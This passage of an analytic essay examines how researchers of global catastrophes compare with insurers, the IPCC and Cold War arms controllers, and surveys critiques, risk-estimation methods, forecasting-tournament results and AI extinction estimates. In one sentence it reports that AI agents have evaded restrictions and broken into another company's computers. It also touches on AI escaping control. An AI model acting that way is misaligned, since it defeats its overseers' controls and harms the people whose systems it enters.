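The rarer disaster costs more than twelve times as much a year on average. But in 10,000 simulated years, the company would lose $50 trillion in only about ten and $200 billion in about 200. The fiftieth most costly year would therefore bring a loss of $200 billion, and the rule would require enough capital to cover that. The required capital would be the same if the rarer disaster cost ten times as much or could not happen.

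The rule still makes sense for insurers. A loss of $50 trillion is about two-fifths of the world's annual economic output, and around 70 times the combined capital of all reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. No company could hold enough capital to cover it, and few customers would pay the premiums needed. Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so for them a loss of $50 trillion is no worse than any other loss that bankrupts the company. Money might also be of little use afterwards, for instance if nobody had grown any grain to buy.

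Insurers also limit their exposure by excluding war and nuclear explosions from ordinary policies and, since Covid-19, pandemics from many business policies. Governments are left to deal with the uninsured losses, but no regulator makes them set money aside. Many of the catastrophes that researchers study would cause losses of this kind. Even a magnitude 7 volcanic eruption, which happens roughly once every 600 years, is too rare for the 1-in-200 rule to cover.

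Some insurers look further than the rule requires. In 2024 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, estimated that a hypothetical conflict that disrupted major trade routes could cost the world economy $14.5 trillion over five years. British actuaries have pointed out that the 1-in-200 standard is stricter than those used in climate policy. Governments have often worked with carbon budgets that carry a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of exceeding their chosen warming limit, and a regulator would close an insurer that accepted such a high chance of failure.

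Catastrophe researchers could use insurers' methods for eruptions, asteroids and solar storms, which modellers can simulate using physics and records of past events. The methods are much less useful for AI or engineered disease, because nobody can realistically simulate 10,000 years of AI accidents. Models also go wrong for familiar hazards. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, they estimated wind damage much better than they accounted for the failure of the levees. Insurers learned from the claims what the models had missed, and modellers revised their programs, but a researcher who leaves something equally important out of a study of nuclear winter may never find out.

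### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC reviews published research instead of doing its own, and its 195 member governments provide most of its money. Its authors are unpaid volunteers. The rules of the IPCC (2018) divide the work into several stages:

1. **Outline.** Experts draft an outline at a special meeting. Governments then decide whether to commission the report, what it should cover and when it should appear.
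2. **Authors.** Governments and approved observer organisations nominate experts. The elected scientists who run each part of the IPCC choose the authors and may add people who were not on the lists. They are supposed to balance scientific views, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. Each team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more.
3. **First review.** Other experts comment on the first draft, usually for eight weeks.
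4. **Second review.** Experts and governments comment on a revised draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not be among its authors.
5. **Acceptance and approval.** Governments *accept* the full report without debating each line. They *approve* its short summary for policymakers line by line.

The IPCC later publishes the drafts of its reports, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume on physical science. Authors also have to say how confident they are in a finding, based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree.

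The IPCC has had a set procedure for correcting mistakes since 2011. It adopted the procedure after its 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a badly wrong claim that came from a campaign group's report. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. Generalists can publish corrections in journals, but they have no shared way to investigate a doubtful claim that several papers repeat.

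### What government approval buys and costs

Approving an IPCC summary usually takes a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the process, drawing on the research literature, participants' accounts and her observation of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022. Delegates question a sentence, and the authors defend or reword it. If a few delegates are still unhappy, they may talk to the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A dispute involving many countries goes to a separate group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

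Governments can't normally change a finding against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, but they can agree among themselves to delete it. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 assessment, recalled that delegates nearly removed a paragraph on climate justice but became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

The laborious approval process makes it hard for governments to dispute the IPCC's findings later. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence in climate negotiations if their own officials approved it. Campaigners also use the summaries as evidence in court. No generalist report has comparable standing, including RAND's 2024 report for the US government.

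The drawback is that authors have to consider what governments will tolerate. De Pryck writes that this can lead them to censor themselves before the meeting begins, though some decide to fight for a disputed finding. Many of the governments' comments make the text clearer, but others make it vaguer. In 2014 delegates clashed over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both subjects could have affected negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some frustrated authors complained that policymakers had written the summary instead of receiving it.

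Approval doesn't bind a government to act, either. After approving the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that it did not endorse all of the findings. A few weeks later, at the UN climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a statement that would have "welcomed" the report.

The need for consensus can also delay the reports. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of the next assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), many countries wanted all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the strongest supporters of a later date for the volumes on the effects of climate change and on cutting emissions. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

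There is a reasonable argument for taking longer, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and the faster timetable would leave them less than three years (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). But the dispute spread to the budget, because some countries thought the proposed spending favoured one timetable. Without an agreed budget, the IPCC can't spend even the money it already has, so by the autumn it was close to having to stop some of its work.

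Governments met online again in the first week of December. They agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until March. Carbon Brief's later *Q&A* (2026) quotes the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, calling the deal a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to join. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

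*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that the agreement keeps the assessment on track, as the IPCC also claimed in its press release. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the volume on physical science, called the press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He agreed that work could continue, but only "under very difficult conditions".

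Generalists don't have these difficulties. Luke Kemp and ten colleagues could publish *Climate Endgame* without any government's permission and discuss human extinction as frankly as they liked, but governments had no obligation to read it.

### The experts behind the 1972 treaty

Nuclear arms controllers offer the closest precedent for what many generalists hope to achieve. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea behind the treaty to a fairly small group of American scientists and strategists who worked on the problem from the 1950s.

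Some of them were economists and mathematicians. These included Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining between enemies, and analysts at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Others were physicists who had worked in wartime weapons laboratories. Several of the physicists joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower set up in 1957 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had worked that year on a secret study of how to defend the country. It convinced him that nothing could really protect the American people in an all-out nuclear war.

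The group's central idea was surprising, because it treated a purely defensive weapon as dangerous. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. Suppose also that one country builds interceptors that can stop 80 warheads:

- **The other country attacks first:** it fires 1,000 warheads and 920 get through, so the interceptors hardly help.
- **The country with interceptors attacks first:** the victim has 100 warheads left to fire back, and only 20 get through.

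The interceptors are therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first. The other country might respond by building more missiles, or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Both would be safer if neither could defend itself well, since each would know that attacking would lead to its own destruction.

Adler describes the spread of the idea as a kind of evolution. The experts developed it, the US government selected it from several competing ideas as a basis for negotiation, and Soviet scientists and officials gradually came to accept it. The two sides' scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, among other places. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument and insisted that defence was moral. Five years later his government signed a treaty based on that argument. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

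Adler calls the group a combination of several factions that joined forces against common rivals. These rivals included people who wanted to win a nuclear war and people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons at once. This is encouraging for generalists because it suggests a network can be influential without being especially united.

However, the experts had help. Many Americans protested in the late 1960s against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 opponents in the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. The interceptors were also expensive and might not have worked, so both governments had good reasons to limit them apart from the experts' theory. Adler makes a strong case that the experts shaped what the two governments agreed, but one successful example can't show how often such groups succeed.

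Their later record is mixed. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security in the 1990s, which a similar network of scientists and strategists supported. Many of the programmes looked promising at first but later faltered, which most accounts attribute to high-level politics and changing national interests. Experts may be better at suggesting how governments could cooperate than at keeping them willing to cooperate.

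Effective altruists have noticed the precedent, and one forum post that links to *The emergence of cooperation* describes the arms controllers as "in many ways similar to the EA community". Both groups were small, mixed several disciplines and liked abstract reasoning. But the arms controllers had one danger to reduce, two governments to persuade and eventually a specific proposal. Adler's definition of an epistemic community includes "a common policy project". The scientists who oppose mirror life have one, as do the AI researchers who want a way to slow AI development, but generalists as a whole do not.

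The arms controllers also had official jobs and access to secret information, which most generalists lack. But the jobs depended on the president's goodwill. Richard Nixon abolished the science committee in 1973, after some current and former members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

### Which differences could the community change?

| Group | Mandate | Main evidence | Money | Who answers for mistakes | Success |
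|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster planners | Governments | Past disasters, surveys of buildings and people | Mostly governments | Officials, and occasionally scientists | Fewer deaths and smaller losses |
| Insurers | Customers and regulators | Past claims, simulated events | Premiums | Managers and shareholders | Profit, and enough capital to pay claims |
| IPCC | Member governments | Published research | Mostly governments, plus unpaid authors | Authors, through a set procedure | Findings that governments accept and use |
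| Arms controllers before 1972 | Official posts, for some | Weapons data, theories of bargaining | Mostly the US government | Presidents and Congress | A treaty, and no nuclear war |
| Generalists | Rarely any | Models, history, expert judgement | A few private donors | Nobody in particular | No agreed measure |

Much of the generalists' evidence is weak because of the hazards they study. Insurers see hurricanes every year, but nobody has seen a nuclear winter or an AI takeover. Generalists also can't point to a falling death rate, because a century without a catastrophe may reflect good work or good luck. Arms controllers had the same difficulty, since they could point to a treaty but nobody can prove that it prevented a war.

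Generalists lack a mandate partly because of choices that governments made. Congress gave NASA the job of finding asteroids, and the UN gave the IPCC the job of assessing climate research. Congress or the UN could create a similar mandate for global catastrophes in general. Generalists can ask for one, but they can't grant it themselves.

The community would be making a mistake if it sought the kind of government approval that the IPCC has. Several of the worst dangers come from governments' own weapons, and line-by-line approval would let the countries that own them object to every sentence. Three of those countries opposed even the creation of the UN's panel on nuclear war. A panel of independent scientists that reports to governments without negotiating its wording with them seems a better model, though governments will be able to ignore its findings more easily.

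Other differences are within the community's control. Generalists could publish reviewers' comments and their own replies, as the IPCC does and as the journal did for the survey by Jehn and colleagues. They could set up a simple procedure for investigating errors in widely cited papers. Before starting a campaign, an institute could name the decision it wants to change and the date when it would consider the campaign a failure if that decision hadn't changed. Most of these steps would cost less than a conference, and none requires more data on global catastrophes.

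Funding is harder to classify. Customers won't pay extra for protection that everyone else gets for free, so the work will always depend on governments or donors. But it depends on so few donors partly because of their decisions and partly because governments are reluctant to pay.

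## Is the community too narrow, and are its risk estimates reliable?

The generalists are a narrow group, and nobody can yet estimate the chance of human extinction reliably. How much this matters is less clear. A government can reasonably prepare for a nuclear winter without sharing the founders' philosophy or knowing the odds. But a donor who moves money from food research to AI safety relies on a view about what matters and a guess about probabilities, and critics have challenged the field on both.

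### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They consider the study of global catastrophes vital, but think its founders built it on values that few people share. They call these values the "techno-utopian approach" and divide it into three beliefs:

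- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to become something better than human.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- **Strong longtermism:** in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is likely to have the best effects on the far future.

The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

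1. These beliefs shaped the usual definitions of existential risk.
2. Most people don't hold them.
3. Researchers who rely on them may study the wrong dangers and recommend remedies that most people would reject.
4. The field has rich donors and access to governments, so its mistakes could affect everyone.

The first step is most convincing for Nick Bostrom's work. In his later papers, humanity fails if it never reaches "technological maturity", meaning something close to the greatest possible control over nature. If people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but invented little, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

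In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more loosely, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wants people to make the world safe first and decide later, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which events would destroy our potential without some idea of what it is. This is a good objection to confident claims about stagnation or dystopia, but a much weaker one to work on preventing extinction. Extinction would rule out almost every future that anyone wants, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding it.

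The evidence for the second step is weaker. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. Neither survey shows how many risk researchers hold the three beliefs. To show the founders' influence, Cremer and Kemp count 1,046 citations of two of Bostrom's papers, against 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different way of thinking about existential risk. But Jehn and colleagues suspect that many authors cite Bostrom only for a definition.

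### Do people alive today provide enough reason?

The main reply to Cremer and Kemp is that nobody needs unusual values to want to prevent a catastrophe. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), using the kind of cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Suppose a programme would lower the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, and valuing each life at $10 million, a fairly typical official figure:

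- average number of American lives saved: 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000
- value of those lives: 340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

The American government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a programme and still pass its own test, even if it ignored future generations and every other country.

By the same method, a programme that lowered the risk by only one in a billion would be worth about $3.4 million to Americans alive today. For someone who counts the whole future, it could still be worth more than almost anything else. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people in a single century implies that such a reduction would save 10<sup>29</sup> lives on average.

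Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, because a large enough prize can justify acting on almost any probability, however small. Cremer and Kemp illustrate it with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if Pascal decides by multiplying the prize by its probability, he should hand over the wallet.

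Several researchers told Cremer and Kemp that the problem does not arise for AI, because an AI catastrophe is far too likely to count as a tiny probability. They may be right, but that doesn't help anyone decide what to do about very unlikely dangers. The founders' values therefore matter most for measures that would do little for people alive today, such as a refuge where a few thousand people might survive a catastrophe, and much less for vaccines, arms control or food reserves.

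### The wrong dangers?

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the founders favoured dangers that could be told as a complete story of how everyone dies. They write that a field that looks for a single hazard of this kind "will end up writing science fiction". They think this led the field to give more attention to AI and less to climate change, although scientists had far more data on the climate. They would rather ask how much each danger adds, directly or indirectly, to the overall risk.

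This complaint was reasonable in 2021. Even Ord had written in *The Precipice* that the case for AI risk was more speculative than the case for any other major risk. The complaint is less persuasive now. The last steps of the argument, which end with AI killing everyone, are still speculative, but researchers have seen AI agents take some of the earlier steps by evading restrictions and breaking into another company's computers. The wider literature didn't neglect the climate either. Jehn and colleagues found that it was the second-largest subject.

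Cremer and Kemp made a stronger case against *technological determinism*, the belief that nobody can stop a useful technology from arriving. They criticized *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe AI rather than delaying AI, and pointed out that people have given up technologies before. For example, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but research on weather modification seems to have dwindled after a 1976 treaty banned its hostile use.

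The field has since moved much closer to this position. Biologists have campaigned against the creation of mirror life, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow AI down. The speed of AI progress probably changed their minds more than an essay on methodology did.

### Dangerous remedies?

Some proposed remedies might themselves create a catastrophe. In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom considered what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to make a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb. One possible answer was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials monitored the recordings and sent police or drones when necessary. Defenders say critics should read the paper as a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp point out that it appeared in a policy journal and listed "ubiquitous real-time worldwide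 surveillance" among its policy implications.

They worry that governments would use the fear of extinction as an excuse to take emergency powers and keep them. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president sole authority to order an attack that could kill millions of people.

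These examples show that the worry is serious, though Cremer and Kemp give no case of a government that introduced surveillance because of research on existential risk. Governments could also misuse the fear of climate change or a pandemic, so the danger is not limited to transhumanists. A practical safeguard is to ask who would control any proposed remedy and how citizens could end it.

### Would citizens make better decisions?

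Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to have more say over which risks are worth taking. They suggest surveys and citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence, discuss it and vote. They also want researchers to separate the science of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of how bad it would be.

Cremer and Kemp base part of their case on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. But the theorem depends on special assumptions, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that it provides little support for claims about real groups. Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars. That is a good reason to prefer democracy, but it doesn't show that a citizens' assembly could judge how likely a laboratory accident is.

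Citizens are better placed than experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent raised this issue in 2000, after other physicists had assessed the fear that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent objected that the acceptable level of risk had depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratories chose to consult. Kent wrote this two years before Bostrom defined existential risk, so small groups of experts were deciding for everyone else before the techno-utopian approach existed.

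Dependence on a few donors may also discourage criticism. In a post that introduced *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. Some of the arguments were about whether funders linked to effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and Kemp still led *Climate Endgame* at the Cambridge centre the following year. But it would be hard to tell whether other researchers had kept their criticism to themselves.

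The community is still mostly male, and most of its authors work in Britain or the United States. Any author can follow Cremer and Kemp's most useful suggestions before that changes, by stating the values behind a risk estimate and saying whether "existential" includes outcomes in which everyone survives. Journalists have often misreported Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

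### How to estimate something that has never happened

In 2020, S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards. They found no single best method, and complained that people in the field often repeat numbers from a poor use of one method when better estimates exist. Seth Baum replied that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results. He also argued that a decision doesn't always need a probability. For example, a plan to share grain after a failed harvest may be worth writing whether the chance of needing it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

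Historical and geological records work best for hazards that have existed for a long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of our species to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7 per cent per century. Cremer and Kemp note that this estimate assumes we are no more vulnerable than people were in the Stone Age.

A short record tells us much less. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The chance of such a long run depends on the chance of an attack in each year:

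- 0.1 per cent a year: 0.999<sup>81</sup> = 92 per cent
- 1 per cent a year: 0.99<sup>81</sup> = 44 per cent
- 5 per cent a year: 0.95<sup>81</sup> = 2 per cent

The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5 per cent, but only weak evidence about whether the chance is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. Over a century, a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent adds up to about a 10 per cent chance of an attack, and 1 per cent adds up to about 63 per cent.

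Researchers can add evidence from false alarms and other close calls. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses them to model how long a civilisation might survive with nuclear weapons on high alert, and finds a yearly risk of roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent. The risk seems to have fallen since the Cold War, but too few years have passed to show by how much. Researchers also have to judge how close each incident came to war, and historians often disagree about this.

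Researchers can also model the steps that would lead to a disaster. In a *fault tree*, they start with the disaster and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, then estimate the probability of each failure. Baum and Tony Barrett have drawn one for AI. The method shows where a safeguard would help, but an analyst can easily leave out a route to disaster or treat two failures as independent when one makes the other more likely. Extinction would require a particularly long chain of events. As *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

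The model itself may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for this:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose their particle accelerator has a calculated risk of one in a billion, and one such argument in 1,000 is flawed. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds ten in a billion, making the overall risk about 11 times the calculated figure. Several independent arguments for safety would reduce the problem. The formula can also lower an estimate, because an argument that AI will probably kill everyone may be flawed too.

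When records and models are not enough to estimate a risk, researchers ask experts. The answers depend on who counts as an expert, who agrees to take part and how the question is worded. The best-known attempt to deal with these problems is a 2022 tournament.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

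The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median estimates for 2100 were:

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from their general outlook rather than their knowledge of a particular danger.

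The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about which dangers were most likely:

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

Ord thinks an engineered disease is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction. Ord's column also includes permanent collapse, but that small difference seems unlikely to explain why the order is reversed. A funder would spend money very differently depending on which column they trusted.

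The organisers had hoped debate would bring the groups together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

The format may be partly to blame. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants later complained about arguing by written comment with mostly anonymous strangers, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. But people can also read the same arguments and weigh them differently. Some participants started from the details of how AI might escape control, and others from the long history of predicted disasters that did not happen.

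The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend months discussing it. The gap between 6 per cent and 1 per cent may therefore partly reflect who signed up.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of participants. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them would probably be smaller, but in 2022 nobody had tested how much smaller.

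### Who was right about AI?

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3 per cent.

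The experts did worse on clean energy. Expecting rapid change had helped them with AI, but it made their hydrogen forecast less accurate. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off.

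Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or extended the existing trend.

More recent evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked a year and a half of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. The heads of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been bolder than most, but he still predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 per cent by September.

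This is a good reason to trust AI experts more than superforecasters about how quickly AI will improve. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control very capable AI and what would happen if they couldn't. Suppose a superforecaster thought there was a 50 per cent chance of such AI by 2100, and a 0.8 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. The superforecaster's estimate of the extinction risk would be 0.4 per cent. Becoming certain that such AI would arrive by 2100 would double that estimate to 0.8 per cent, well below the 3 per cent that AI experts gave in 2022.

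The tournament's results support this caution, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The next large group of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 1 per cent.

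Even waiting until 2100 would reveal very little about which group's estimate is better. The superforecasters put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then at 99.6 per cent, and the experts put it at 97 per cent. Nobody could compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would only slightly favour the superforecasters, because it is almost equally likely on either estimate.

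### The Lancet Commission's list

Doctors and health economists have recently used the tournament's figures too. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published its report on threats to health this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) describes the launch in Berlin, where the co-chair Natalia Kanem said that two threats carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction": nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons.

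The commission measured most threats in *disability-adjusted life years*, each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It listed a threat only if better policy could prevent at least a billion of these lost years by 2100, about twice the toll of Covid-19. Seventeen threats qualified, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026). Besides the two that might cause extinction, they include smoking, air pollution, climate change and natural pandemics. Obesity has the largest avoidable toll, at 23.1 billion years.

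This method doesn't give extra weight to a vast posthuman future, so the list is useful evidence that people outside the founders' tradition can also take extinction seriously. A rough calculation shows how extinction compares with the other threats on the same measure. If everyone alive died, and each person would otherwise have had 40 more years of healthy life, the loss would be 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion years. Multiplying by the tournament's two estimates for AI gives:

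- superforecasters: 320 billion × 0.004 = 1.3 billion years
- AI experts: 320 billion × 0.03 = 9.6 billion years

Both figures are large enough for the commission's list, but even the higher one is less than half the toll from obesity. Including AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone, or counting later generations, would raise the totals. A ranking can therefore depend heavily on the value placed on people not yet born, even when everyone accepts the same probabilities.

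The extinction estimates are the weakest part of the commission's work. Anderson points out that the figures for AI come from the 2022 tournament. Both groups of forecasters made their estimates before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both went on to underestimate AI. The figures are not new evidence, even though they appear in a new report in a famous journal.

The commission was also inconsistent about what to leave out. It excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely this century, which is fair for asteroids but more debatable for volcanoes, since smaller eruptions could still ruin harvests. It excluded mirror life because nobody has made it and it is too early to quantify the harm. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI either, but the commission could use an estimate from a forecasting tournament. A danger may therefore be left off such a list only because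 no tournament has covered it.

### Do the warnings serve companies or donors?

Critics have accused people who warn about AI of serving their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests whose cost would ruin a small rival. Critics were similarly suspicious when AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026.

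There is some evidence for these charges. Anthropic's leaders have become very rich from a technology they call dangerous. Several of the biggest donors to AI safety also invested early in the company. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament came from the movement those donors fund, so a reader who sees the 3 per cent estimate in *The Lancet* may not realise how closely some of its sources are connected to the donors.

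But the industry's interests are mixed. The main industry group in the 2026 elections spent money opposing tighter regulation, and OpenAI's president was one of its donors. California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is almost the opposite of what a company trying to burden its small rivals would have wanted.

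The simplest version of the charge, that donors paid people to be afraid, also doesn't fit the timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI years before there was much money in it. Some later warnings involved personal sacrifice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in 2026. Donors may still have helped such people reach a larger audience.

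Executives' self-interest doesn't make their estimates of AI risk wrong, but it is a good reason not to count them as independent evidence. The estimates are also hard to compare. Anderson reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI will kill everyone within ten years. That is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. Hubinger's forecast is also unusual because it covers a period short enough for many readers to see whether it comes true.
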